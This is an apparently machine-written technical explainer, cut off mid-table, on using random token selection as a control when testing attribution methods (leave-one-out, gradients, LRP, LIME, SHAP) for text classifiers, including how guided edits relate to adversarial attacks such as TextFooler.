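# Random token selection as a baseline for explanation-guided perturbation of text classifiers

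## Explanations, guided edits and the random control

Random token selection is a control condition in experiments on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Many methods explain a classifier's decision by ranking the words of the text according to how much each contributed to it. Researchers can test such a ranking by editing the top-ranked words and recording how much worse the classifier does. In the control, they make the same kind of edit to the same number of words, picked at random. If the random edits reduce the classifier's performance just as much, the ranking was no better than a random choice of words.

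People want such explanations because a classifier can have high accuracy and still be bad. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. But the explanation of one prediction relied mainly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An engineer who learns this can repair the training data, but only if the explanation describes the classifier correctly, which it may not.

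### Scores, labels and attributions

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (the examples below use whole words). It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to compute one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability.

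Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used a classifier that sorts movie-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, so each sentence gets five probabilities and one label. An edit can lower the highest probability from 0.98 to 0.60 without changing the label, so many tests track the score instead. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define the score as the probability or logit of the class that the model predicts for the original text, and they keep that class fixed when they score edited versions.

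An attribution scores each token by how much it contributed to a particular prediction. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) defines it as a function that assigns every token a real number, positive if the token counts towards the predicted label and negative if it counts against. For example, when Arras and colleagues explained the class "very positive" for the review sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", one of their two methods gave "worthy" a positive score and "difficult" a negative one.

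An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model behaves on the input explained. A faithful attribution need not look sensible to a person. One that singles out "Posting" looks absurd but may be faithful, because the classifier may in fact rely on that word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that checking attributions against passages marked by human annotators confuses faithfulness with plausibility. There is also no known correct attribution to check against. The same survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of those rankings must therefore be poor predictors of how the model responds when someone edits the words.

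### Where the token scores come from

The simplest score is leave-one-out importance, the change in the classifier's score when one token is deleted or masked. For token $i$ in text $x$ this is $s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$, where $s$ is the class score and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the token. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to movie reviews, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the classifier gave the correct label a higher likelihood without it.

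Leave-one-out can miss the importance of redundant words. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive as long as it contains at least one of two words of praise. If a review contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, though deleting both flips the label. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with a greedy procedure that removed one feature at a time. It did poorly on decision trees, where a single removal often had no effect on the prediction.

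Gradient attribution scores words using derivatives instead of deleting them. The derivative of the class score with respect to each number in a token's embedding measures the effect of a very small change in that number, and one backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. To get one score per word, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, squared the derivatives and summed them over the 300 numbers that represented each word. Squaring removes the sign, so a high score shows that the classifier is sensitive to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the class. In the 2017 experiments on movie reviews, "thrilling" received a fairly high gradient score for the class "very negative".

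A gradient can also be small even when a word matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The function rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but by $x = 1$ the curve has flattened and the gradient is only about 0.034. Integrated gradients, a common fix, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral reference input to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method, also works backwards through the network, dividing the class score among the inputs of each layer roughly in proportion to what each contributed. LRP scores keep their sign, and LRP was the method used to separate "worthy" from "difficult" above.

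Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words removed and obtains the class probability for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. To keep the result readable, LIME limits the number of words with a nonzero coefficient. In their experiments with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit at ten words and used 15,000 copies for each explanation.

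SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the tokens of a text one at a time. Before the first, the best guess at the class score is its average over all inputs, the base value. Each token is credited with the change in the expected score when it arrives, and SHAP averages that credit over every possible order of arrival:

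$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the expected class score when only the tokens in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. The scores and the base value add up to the classifier's output. In the example with two words of praise, the word that comes first in an ordering gets all the credit and the other gets none, so each word's score averages one half, whereas leave-one-out gave each word zero.

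Computing Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, since a text of only 20 tokens has more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets with a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this regression return Shapley values and showed that LIME's heuristic weights do not.

### Two uses for the same edits

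Guided editing selects tokens to edit by attribution or another importance score, usually starting with the highest. Researchers do this to test the explanation. If the prediction depended heavily on "worthy", deleting it should lower the predicted class's probability more than deleting "into" would. *Comprehensiveness*, a standard measure of faithfulness, is the drop in that probability after a guided deletion.

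Guided edits have a different purpose in adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the input that makes a classifier go wrong, such as a rewording that gets a spam message through a filter. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) break each attack into a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and a set of constraints. One common search method ranks the tokens by importance and edits them in that order, because starting with the influential tokens keeps the total change small. The ranking can be based on the change in the loss when a token is deleted or masked, or on the size of its gradient. The survey also proposes LIME and SHAP.

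The same code can therefore be used to attack a classifier or to test an explanation, and much of the evidence on random baselines comes from attack research. However, the two uses have different criteria for success. An attacker wants to change the label with few edits, and preferably few calls to the classifier, while preserving the text's meaning. Deleting "worthy" from the review sentence is a poor attack because a human reader might no longer call the remainder positive either. It is still a good test of an explanation, since such a test doesn't require the edited text to keep its meaning.

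Whether an attack succeeds is also a separate question from whether the explanation is informative. Suppose guided edits lower the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.70, while random edits lower it only to 0.97. The attack has failed because the label has not changed, but the explanation has identified words that matter. If instead any two edits would flip the label, every attack succeeds, and that success is no evidence that the explanation is informative.

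Li and colleagues trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. They offered the result as an explanation, although the method sounds like an adversarial attack. They distinguished the two by arguing that adversarial examples expose a model's flaws and are usually a poor guide to how it reaches a decision.

### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

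Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the earlier example, "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", a 0.95 probability of being positive. An attribution ranks "worthy" and "entry" highest, and deleting both lowers the probability to 0.40 and flips the label. The attribution may have found the words that matter, or the classifier may handle any mangled sentence badly, since the remaining text, "a into a very difficult genre", is ungrammatical and a quarter shorter than the original. If deleting "into" and "genre" also lowers the probability to 0.40, the drop is not evidence that "worthy" was important. If most random pairs leave the probability near 0.90, the choice of words made the difference. Over a thousand reviews, the flipped labels add up to a fall in accuracy, which is open to the same doubt.

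Accuracy after guided removal can be misleading without a random control. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) reports tests of a convolutional network on Yelp reviews. The features removed were columns of the matrix that represents a document, which are not quite words, but the same reasoning applies. As removals rose from 50 to 150, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 98% to 96.4% with gradient-guided removal and from 99.5% to 92.7% with random removal. At 150 removals, the gradient scores were therefore worse than chance at finding features whose loss reduces accuracy, although the guided figures alone might suggest that they had some success. LRP-guided removal of 150 features left accuracy on positive reviews at 2.1%, far below the random control. On negative reviews it did worse than the control, leaving accuracy at 95.65% compared with 92.35% after random removal.

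A random control means running the experiment twice, on the same texts and with the same classifier. In the guided arm, attribution or another importance score determines which tokens to edit, while in the random arm the tokens are drawn at random. Everything else stays the same, including the edit budget (the number or share of tokens that may be changed in a text) and the edit rule (what happens to a chosen token, such as deletion, masking or replacement by a synonym). The edits in both arms cause some loss, called degradation, which can be measured as a fall in the predicted class's score, a fall in accuracy or a changed label. The result of interest is the excess degradation, which is the guided arm's loss minus the random arm's average loss.

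Researchers have used this design on text since at least 2016. That year, Arras and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero and averaged the random deletion results over ten runs. On documents the classifier had initially labeled correctly, accuracy fell significantly faster under gradient-guided deletion than under random deletion, and faster still under LRP. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) used a random sequence of 50 words per document, again over ten runs. The practice continues in *TabSHAP* (2026), which applies SHAP-style scores to table rows written out as text and compares its deletion order with a random permutation.

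A random control can easily change more than the choice of words. The random baseline in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), a study of attacks, shuffles the order in which words are edited and also picks the replacement words at random. This is a reasonable baseline for a whole attack, but it changes the edit rule as well as the choice of words, so the gap between it and a guided attack cannot be credited to the ranking alone.

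The perturbation budget can also differ between methods without being noticed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines tests that keep or drop each token with a probability set by its attribution score. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in one kind of test and removes more of it in the other, which alone can improve its result. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling every method's scores until the expected number of retained words is equal. The methods they compare under this correction include a baseline that gives each token a uniformly random score.

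## What the random baseline subtracts

The formula for leave-one-out importance extends directly from one token to a set $S$. With $s$ as before and $x_{\setminus S}$ for the text $x$ without the tokens in $S$, the degradation from deleting them is

$$D(S) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})$$

If $S$ is $T_k$, the set of the $k$ tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and $s$ is a probability, then $D(S)$ is comprehensiveness. Excess degradation subtracts from this the average drop over all sets of the same size. For a text of $n$ tokens,

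$$E(k) = D(T_k) - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|S|=k} D(S).$$

A six-token sentence has only 15 pairs of tokens, so experimenters can list them all. A 50-token review has more than ten billion sets of ten tokens, so they have to estimate the average from a sample. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to get this estimate, which is to rerun the whole masking procedure with a random explanation in place of the real one.

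*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of faithfulness on this comparison. The paper applies it to performance over a whole dataset, but the same logic applies to the score on one text.

Subtracting the random average never changes which of two explanations scores higher on the same text at the same budget, because the same amount is subtracted from both. Shanklin and colleagues treat two criteria as equivalent when one is a positive rescaling and shift of the other, with constants that may depend on the text and the model but not on the explanation. By that standard, excess degradation and comprehensiveness are equivalent at a fixed budget. The subtraction matters when judging whether a ranking is better than random selection, and when pooling results over texts or classifiers, since the random average varies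 between them.

### When the effects of tokens add up

The random average has a simple form if the classifier is additive, meaning that its score is a constant plus a fixed weight $w_i$ for each token present. Deleting a set of tokens then costs exactly the sum of their weights. Each token belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets, which is a share of $k/n$, so

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|S|=k} D(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i.$$

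In an additive model, the weights sum to the difference between the score of the full text and the score of an empty one. The random mean therefore depends on the total evidence in the text, not on which tokens contain it.

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "the plot is dull and lifeless" negative, where "dull" adds 2.0 to the negative score, "lifeless" adds 1.5, "plot" adds 0.3 and the other three words add nothing. An attribution that recovers these weights ranks the two adjectives highest, and deleting them lowers the score by 3.5. Each word appears in five of the 15 possible pairs, or 2/6 of them, so deleting a random pair lowers the score by $2/6 \times 3.8 = 1.27$ on average. The excess degradation is $3.5 - 1.27 = 2.23$.

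The additive excess also equals $k$ times the gap between the average weight of the chosen tokens and the average weight of all tokens. A correct attribution can therefore have an excess of zero. If the same total of 3.8 were spread evenly over the six words, every pair would have a combined weight of 1.27, and no ranking could beat a random draw. A further guided deletion raises the excess only if the new token's weight is above the average for the text, which here is 0.63. Also deleting "plot", whose weight is 0.3, lowers the excess from 2.23 to 1.90. Once all six words are gone, the guided and random arms have deleted the same tokens and the excess is zero.

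Whether the effects of deletions add up depends on the score as well as the classifier. Suppose there are two classes and the weights above add up to the log-odds of "negative", with an empty text at even odds. The full sentence then has a 0.978 probability of being "negative". Deleting "dull" lowers this by 0.12 and deleting "lifeless" lowers it by 0.07, but deleting both lowers it by 0.40, about twice the sum. The probability curve is nearly flat close to 1, so the first deletion lowers the probability less than the second. In this case, the $k/n$ rule holds exactly for the log-odds but fails for the probability.

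### When two words do the same job

Now suppose one harsh adjective is enough for the classifier. The sentence gets 3.0 if it contains "dull", "lifeless" or both, and "plot" still adds 0.3. As with the two words of praise in the earlier example, leave-one-out gives both adjectives zero. It gives "plot" 0.3, so "plot" ranks first and the other five words tie at zero. Its top pair is "plot" and any one of the five, and deleting that pair lowers the score by 0.3.

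Of the 15 possible pairs, the two adjectives together cost 3.0, the five pairs that include "plot" cost 0.3 each, and the remaining nine cost nothing. The total is 4.5 and the mean is 0.3. Leave-one-out has an excess of exactly zero. (The exact tie is an accident of the numbers. If "plot" added only 0.2, the leave-one-out pair would cost 0.20 against a random mean of 0.27, which is worse than chance.)

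Shapley values work better on this sentence. Each adjective gets 1.5, half of the 3.0, and "plot" gets 0.3. The two adjectives are now the top pair, so the drop is 3.0 and the excess is 2.7.

Leave-one-out is not wrong about any of the words, since deleting "dull" alone causes no drop. With a budget of one deletion, leave-one-out gives the best possible choice and the Shapley order does worse than chance, as this table of average drops shows. Where leave-one-out has ties, the figures average over the ways of breaking them.

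| Words deleted | Random mean | Leave-one-out order | Shapley order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 3.30 |

Using a list of single deletions to pick a pair assumes that the separate drops add up to the joint drop, and here they don't. With three or more deletions, leave-one-out does worse than the random arm because it always deletes "plot" first, which leaves it one fewer chance to hit both adjectives by luck.

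Researchers working on classifier explanations in general have long known about this weakness. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate it with the expression "1 OR 1", in which hiding either value leaves the result certain. Their remedy is the Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show that a token's leave-one-out score, divided by $n$, is the part of its Shapley value that comes from orderings in which the token arrives last. For "dull", that part is zero, and its entire Shapley value of 1.5 comes from orderings in which it arrives before "lifeless".

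Real classifiers behave like this too. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives an example from DistilBERT, a small transformer model, trained on movie reviews. The model classified "a bad movie" as negative with a confidence of 0.9981. Adding "terrible" raised the confidence to 0.9983, and adding "awful" and "horrible" as well raised it to 0.9984. Removing three of the four insults from the longest version would therefore lower the confidence by only 0.0003. The difference is small even in log-odds, at about 0.17, so the flattening of the probability curve near 1 does not fully explain it.

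A less artificial case comes from *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of classifiers that choose among a short list of options. One classifier, Laya, sorted requests to a voice assistant by intent. For a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" accounted for 0.995 of the 0.997 probability. For a request to be notified about calendar events, the probability was 0.9999 and no single deletion changed the decision. The audit attributes this second result to redundant evidence, but I would not rule out that the decision depended little on the request's wording. The probability stayed close to its starting value for nearly the whole sequence of deletions, and in 41.9% of cases the same fine-tuned model gave the same answer to an empty request as to the full text.

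Recomputing the scores after each deletion is a partial remedy. In the invented sentence, leave-one-out still removes "plot" first and then picks at random among five tied words. If it picks an adjective, the other adjective's score rises from zero to 3.0, and that adjective is deleted next. The average drop after three deletions rises from 0.60 to 1.50, twice the random mean. Madsen and colleagues use recomputation for a related problem. They retrain the classifier after each round of masking, and the retrained classifier can learn to rely on words that the original ignored. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the second sentence still reveals the sentiment after "great" is masked. On a dataset of very long texts about diabetes, gradient scores beat random masking only when recomputed at each round.

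Leave-one-out can still be useful. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, its order reduced the average probability faster than a random order did in all four combinations of model and language, with 1,000 requests in each. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read scanned documents, and a form of leave-one-out was the most faithful overall. Redundancy is a reason to expect leave-one-out to fail on particular texts, but how often it fails depends on the classifier and the data.

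For short inputs, the random baseline can be computed exactly instead of sampled. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* splits each request into at most eight pieces, scores every subset (at most 256), and ranks an explanation's deletion order against all possible orders. For Laya, the exact Shapley order averaged the 92nd or 93rd percentile. It beat leave-one-out by 5 to 23 percentile points in all six comparisons, which included two versions of a commercial classifier.

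### Words that depend on each other

Redundancy is one kind of interaction, which is any difference between the joint effect of two deletions and the sum of their separate effects. For tokens $i$ and $j$, write it as

$$b_{ij} = D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\}).$$

If there are no interactions among three or more tokens, the random mean is

$$\frac{k}{n} \sum_i D(\{i\}) + \frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}.$$

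The second fraction is the chance that a random set of $k$ tokens contains a given pair. In the redundant sentence, $b_{ij}$ is 3.0 for the two adjectives and zero for every other pair, so the mean is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, as before. In a 100-word text with ten random deletions, the chance of deleting both members of a particular pair is 0.9%. A ranking that places both members of a redundant pair near the top can therefore have a very large excess in a long text. Stopping at pairs seems reasonable, at least for short inputs, because in the same audit single pieces and pairs explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in Laya's log-odds across subsets.

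Interactions can also be negative. Suppose "the plot is not bad overall" scores 3.0 for the positive class only if "not" and "bad" are both present. Deleting either word or both lowers the score by 3.0, so $b_{ij}$ is −3.0. Nine of the 15 pairs include at least one of the two words, which makes the random mean 1.8. A guided arm that deletes both words has an excess of 1.2, even though those are exactly the words that matter. With one deletion, the excess would have been 2.0. The second deletion doesn't lower the guided arm's score any further, but it raises the random mean from 1.0 to 1.8.

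*Explaining Explanations* found that DistilBERT had learned an interaction of this kind between "not" and "bad", which a simpler convolutional network failed to capture fully. An attribution with one number per token cannot distinguish such a phrase from a redundant pair. "Not", "bad", "dull" and "lifeless" all have Shapley values of 1.5, because the method splits 3.0 equally within each pair. Yet deleting one word removes the full 3.0 only for "not" and "bad", since either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough to preserve it.

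Testing words one at a time has the same limit when the aim is to improve a classifier. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of legal texts, points out that removing single words cannot reveal a gain that appears only when several are removed together.

### What cancels and what remains

Subtracting the random baseline removes the classifier's average sensitivity to $k$ edits of a given kind. For instance, if removing any two words lowered the score in the additive example by a further 0.5, perhaps because the resulting text is ungrammatical and unlike the training data, the guided drop would rise from 3.5 to 4.0. The random mean would rise from 1.27 to 1.77, so the excess would stay at 2.23.

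That shared part can be large. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an area of 1 under the deletion curve means the probability never fell. For the fine-tuned Laya model in Portuguese, the area was 0.790 with random deletion and 0.631 with leave-one-out, so the average losses were 0.210 and 0.369. Random deletion caused 57% as much loss as guided deletion, and 62% to 64% as much in the other three combinations. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because both curves start with the full text and end with an empty one.

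However, the random mean includes the effect of deleting real evidence by chance as well as any harm from mangled text. In the original additive example, mangling did no harm, so the mean random drop of 1.27 came entirely from deleted evidence. The excess of 2.23 therefore understates the two adjectives' contribution, which was 3.5. The mean also doesn't describe a typical draw. In the redundant sentence, nine of the 15 pairs produce no drop and a single pair accounts for two thirds of the total, so judging a result on one text also requires the spread of the random drops.

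Saifullah and colleagues used random edits alone to measure this average sensitivity. They replaced 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of a document's words and image patches with neutral values, averaged the model's performance over three random draws, and used the results to choose among possible neutral values. The average sensitivity depends on the edit rule and the share of the text edited, so a random mean from one setup cannot serve as the baseline for another.

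Subtracting the random baseline doesn't remove interactions among the chosen words or side effects that vary from word to word. Deleting "dull" from "the plot is dull and lifeless" leaves "the plot is and lifeless", while deleting "the" leaves something close to a headline. If broken grammar hurts the classifier, the two deletions do different amounts of harm for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the baseline removes only the average of that harm.

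Subtracting the random baseline also leaves in any advantage that comes from the kind of word chosen. Half the words in "the plot is dull and lifeless" are function words with no weight, and a random draw often selects them. A rule that picks two of the three content words at random, without using the classifier, has an average drop of $2/3 \times 3.8$, or 2.53, in the additive example. This is 1.27 above the random mean, or 57% of the correct attribution's excess, and it comes only from distinguishing adjectives and nouns from other words.

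## Drawing the random words and fixing the number of edits

The excess depends on which words the random arm may draw, so experimenters have to decide whether to include function words. They also have to make the same number of edits in both arms, which is hard with adversarial attacks because many of them keep editing a text until its label changes.

### How to build the random arm

1. Choose texts that the classifier labels correctly and that are long enough for the largest budget. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* used only newsgroup posts of at least 100 tokens, so deleting 50 words never removed more than half of a post.
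2. For each text, list the words that the edit rule can change. Both arms choose from this pool.
3. Set the budget $k$ before any editing starts.
4. In the guided arm, take the $k$ words in the pool with the highest scores. In the random arm, shuffle the pool and take the first $k$ words. One shuffle then serves every budget, because the set for five edits is part of the set for ten, just as it is in the guided ranking.
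5. Apply the same edit rule in both arms. If the guided arm tries 50 synonyms for each word and keeps the most damaging one, the random arm has to do so too.
6. Count the words that actually changed, then repeat with new shuffles and average the damage.

Ten shuffles are enough for an average over thousands of texts. With ten, the accuracies in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* had a standard deviation below 0.0141. Measuring the effect on a single text takes many more. In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) drew 100 sets of ten words from each of 990 movie reviews and deleted them. A convolutional network gave a different label to 12,873 (13%) of the 99,000 edited reviews. If every review's label flipped at that rate, ten draws from one review would produce no flips about a quarter of the time.

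The random draw may include words that the guided arm chose. The formula for excess degradation allows this, since it averages over all sets of $k$ words. Some experimenters draw only from the words that the guided arm left over, which increases the excess. In the additive version of "the plot is dull and lifeless", the four words other than the two adjectives have a total weight of 0.3, so a random pair of them has a total weight of 0.15 on average, and the excess rises from 2.23 to 3.35. Results from the two methods are not interchangeable, because drawing from the leftover words compares the chosen words with the rejected ones, while drawing from all the words compares having a ranking with having none.

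### The pool

Stop words are very common words, mostly function words such as "the". The comparison tests whether the attribution beats a blind choice if the pool includes stop words, but if they are excluded, it tests whether the attribution beats a choice by someone who can tell function words from content words but knows nothing about the classifier. In the example, restricting the random arm to "plot", "dull" and "lifeless" lowers the correct attribution's excess from 2.23 to 0.97.

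*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) filters out stop words in its attack, TextFooler, to avoid breaking the grammar. This filter makes it harder to test an explanation, because stop-word lists often contain negations. If the guided arm cannot edit "not", it cannot show that the classifier relies on that word in "the plot is not bad overall". Whether or not stop words are filtered, the same rule has to apply to both arms. If only the guided arm skips them, the random arm uses up edits on words like "the", and the effect of the filter is mistaken for an effect of the attribution.

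Two arms can edit the same number of words but different numbers of tokens, because transformer classifiers split rare words into pieces. Suppose a classifier reads "lifeless" as "life" and "less" and every other word in the sentence as one token. Deleting the two adjectives removes three of the seven tokens, while deleting a random pair of words removes 2.33 on average. Some ways of scoring words make the imbalance worse. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), a method for detecting adversarial text, adds up the gradient scores of a word's pieces, which favors words with many pieces. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) takes the mean instead and ignores punctuation.

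Leaving out words that the tokenizer splits can weaken the guided arm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried this in *BERT-ATTACK* with a word-replacement attack, and the classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp reviews.

An edit can also leave a word unchanged. Synonym replacement fails on words without an acceptable synonym, and dropping diacritical marks, one of the edits that Chrabąszcz and colleagues made to Polish texts, fails on words without any. If the random arm draws such words and moves on, it makes fewer edits than its budget allows. Experimenters can remove these words from the pool beforehand or keep drawing until $k$ words have changed. Excluding them sometimes makes a negligible difference. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero, which has no effect on words outside the embedding vocabulary because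 their embeddings are already zero. A second random arm that skipped those words gave almost the same results as the first.

### Matching the random words to the guided ones

A stricter random arm matches each word the attribution method selects with a random word that resembles it, for example in part of speech. If the method selects two nouns and an adjective, the random arm also draws two nouns and an adjective from the same text. A difference between the arms then can't be due to the method selecting more nouns than a random draw would.

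Part of speech alone probably affects how much an edit lowers performance. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed every noun from tests in which a language model has to judge whether one text follows from another. OLMo 3 7B, a recent open model, kept 68% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, 40% on RTE and 3% on the second round of ANLI. Nouns are a large part of most sentences, so some of that loss must come from the amount of text removed rather than the type of word.

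Samadi and Sullivan also conclude that nouns and verbs matter most, but their evidence is weaker. They point out that 81.7% of the draws that changed the label included at least one noun. Even if only 16% of the words in a review were nouns, more than 80% of all ten-word draws would contain one, whether or not the label changed. The 81.7% would be informative if compared with the same percentage for draws that did not change the label.

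Matching on part of speech can leave no alternative words to draw. The example sentence has two adjectives, and the attribution picks both, so the matched random arm has to pick the same two and the excess is zero. Longer texts offer more alternatives, but experimenters should report how many texts had none.

Matching on frequency tests whether an attribution merely picks out rare words. *TAME* (2026) shows why this can matter, although it scores tokens in training data rather than in a classifier's input. It studies language models that behave badly in general after training on bad medical advice. The scores correlated at 0.68 with how unpredictable each token was, and words that overstate certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", scored high. Among tokens of similar predictability, these words were still over-represented among the high scorers by a median factor of 1.86 in Llama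 models, but only 1.10 in Qwen models, so rarity explained most of the apparent pattern in Qwen. For a classifier, the equivalent is to sort words into bands by training-data frequency and draw each random word from the same band as its guided counterpart.

The position of the drawn words can matter too. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) attacked models that find names of people, places and organizations in text. The replacements that fooled the models were mostly within one or two words of the name. Words drawn at random from a long sentence will usually be further away, so an attribution could beat the random baseline just by selecting words near the name. Drawing random words at the same distances from the name as the attribution's words would remove that advantage.

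Whether the chosen words are next to each other also matters, because cutting a whole phrase leaves a different kind of text from cutting scattered words. The random baseline in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) had the same total number of words as the model-selected passages, divided into the same average number of separate spans. That study used human judges, but the procedure would work equally well for a classifier.

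Equal word counts don't guarantee equal disruption. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) blocked a language model's attention to certain "hub" tokens in other paragraphs. Much of the hubs' apparent effect came from the number of links between paragraphs they took part in. Blocking the same number of random tokens barely changed the outcome measure, but blocking random sets that removed the same number of links changed it substantially.

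Matching the control to the guided deletions doesn't always shrink the gap between their effects. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) compares deleting the parts of a recording that a predictor marked as important to a speech recognition model with deleting equally loud parts. For Voxtral, one of the models, the guided deletions raised the word error rate by 0.53 to 0.88 more than the loudness-matched deletions did. The margin over random deletion was about the same, so loudness did not explain the result. Another control deleted the loudest parts, but it was less informative because those parts are mostly speech, which the model needs.

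An explanation can still be correct if its excess over the random arm shrinks after matching. If a sentiment classifier relies on adjectives, an attribution that ranks adjectives first is correct, but restricting the random arm to adjectives removes that advantage from the comparison. I would report the unmatched comparison first and use the matched ones to find out where its excess comes from.

### Editing the lowest-scored words first

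Another control edits the lowest-scored words first. If the ranking is informative, this reversed order should normally do less damage than a random one, and the guided order should do the most.

The reversed order can also help explain the damage in the random arm. In the version of the additive example where mangling the text lowers the classifier's output by an extra 0.5, deleting a random pair of words lowers it by 1.77 on average. Deleting the lowest-scored pair, two function words, lowers it by only the 0.5, so the remaining 1.27 in the random arm comes from evidence deleted by chance.

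*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a similar baseline for experiments that edit prompts. It compares a targeted edit, such as swapping a person's gender, with a "benign" edit that changes the prompt superficially and should not affect the output. Unlike a random edit, a benign edit is meant to leave the evidence in the text unchanged.

Whether the lowest-scored words are harmless depends on whether scores can be negative. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* tested this on posts that the classifier had got wrong, with scores computed for the correct class. Accuracy on those posts starts at zero, so deletions can only raise it. Deleting the words with the lowest LRP scores raised it the most, because LRP scores can be negative and those words counted against the correct class. Deleting the words with the lowest gradient scores raised it less than random deletion did. Gradient scores are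 never negative, and most of the lowest were zero, which suggests that those words had little effect either way. Arras and colleagues later got the same result for gradient scores on movie reviews. When scores can be negative, the words scored closest to zero are therefore the ones to use as a harmless control.

Redundant words can reverse the expected ranking. In the version of the sentence where either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough, three deletions in leave-one-out order lower the score by 0.60, compared with 0.75 for three random deletions. The reversed order lowers it the most, by 0.90, because it keeps "plot" and is more likely to delete both adjectives.

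### TextFooler with a fixed share of words

TextFooler provides the clearest large test of word choice at a fixed budget. The first of its two attack steps ranks words by leave-one-out importance, which is how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls when a word is deleted. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance.

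In the second step, TextFooler goes down the ranking and replaces one word at a time. For each word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and uses a separate similarity model to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining synonyms change the label, TextFooler uses the one of these that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

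To find out how much the ranking contributed, Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, keeping the replacement step and the share of edited words the same. They used BERT as the classifier and tested it on short movie reviews, news articles sorted by topic (AG News), and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last two rows of this table are differences between the accuracies.

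| | Movie reviews | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
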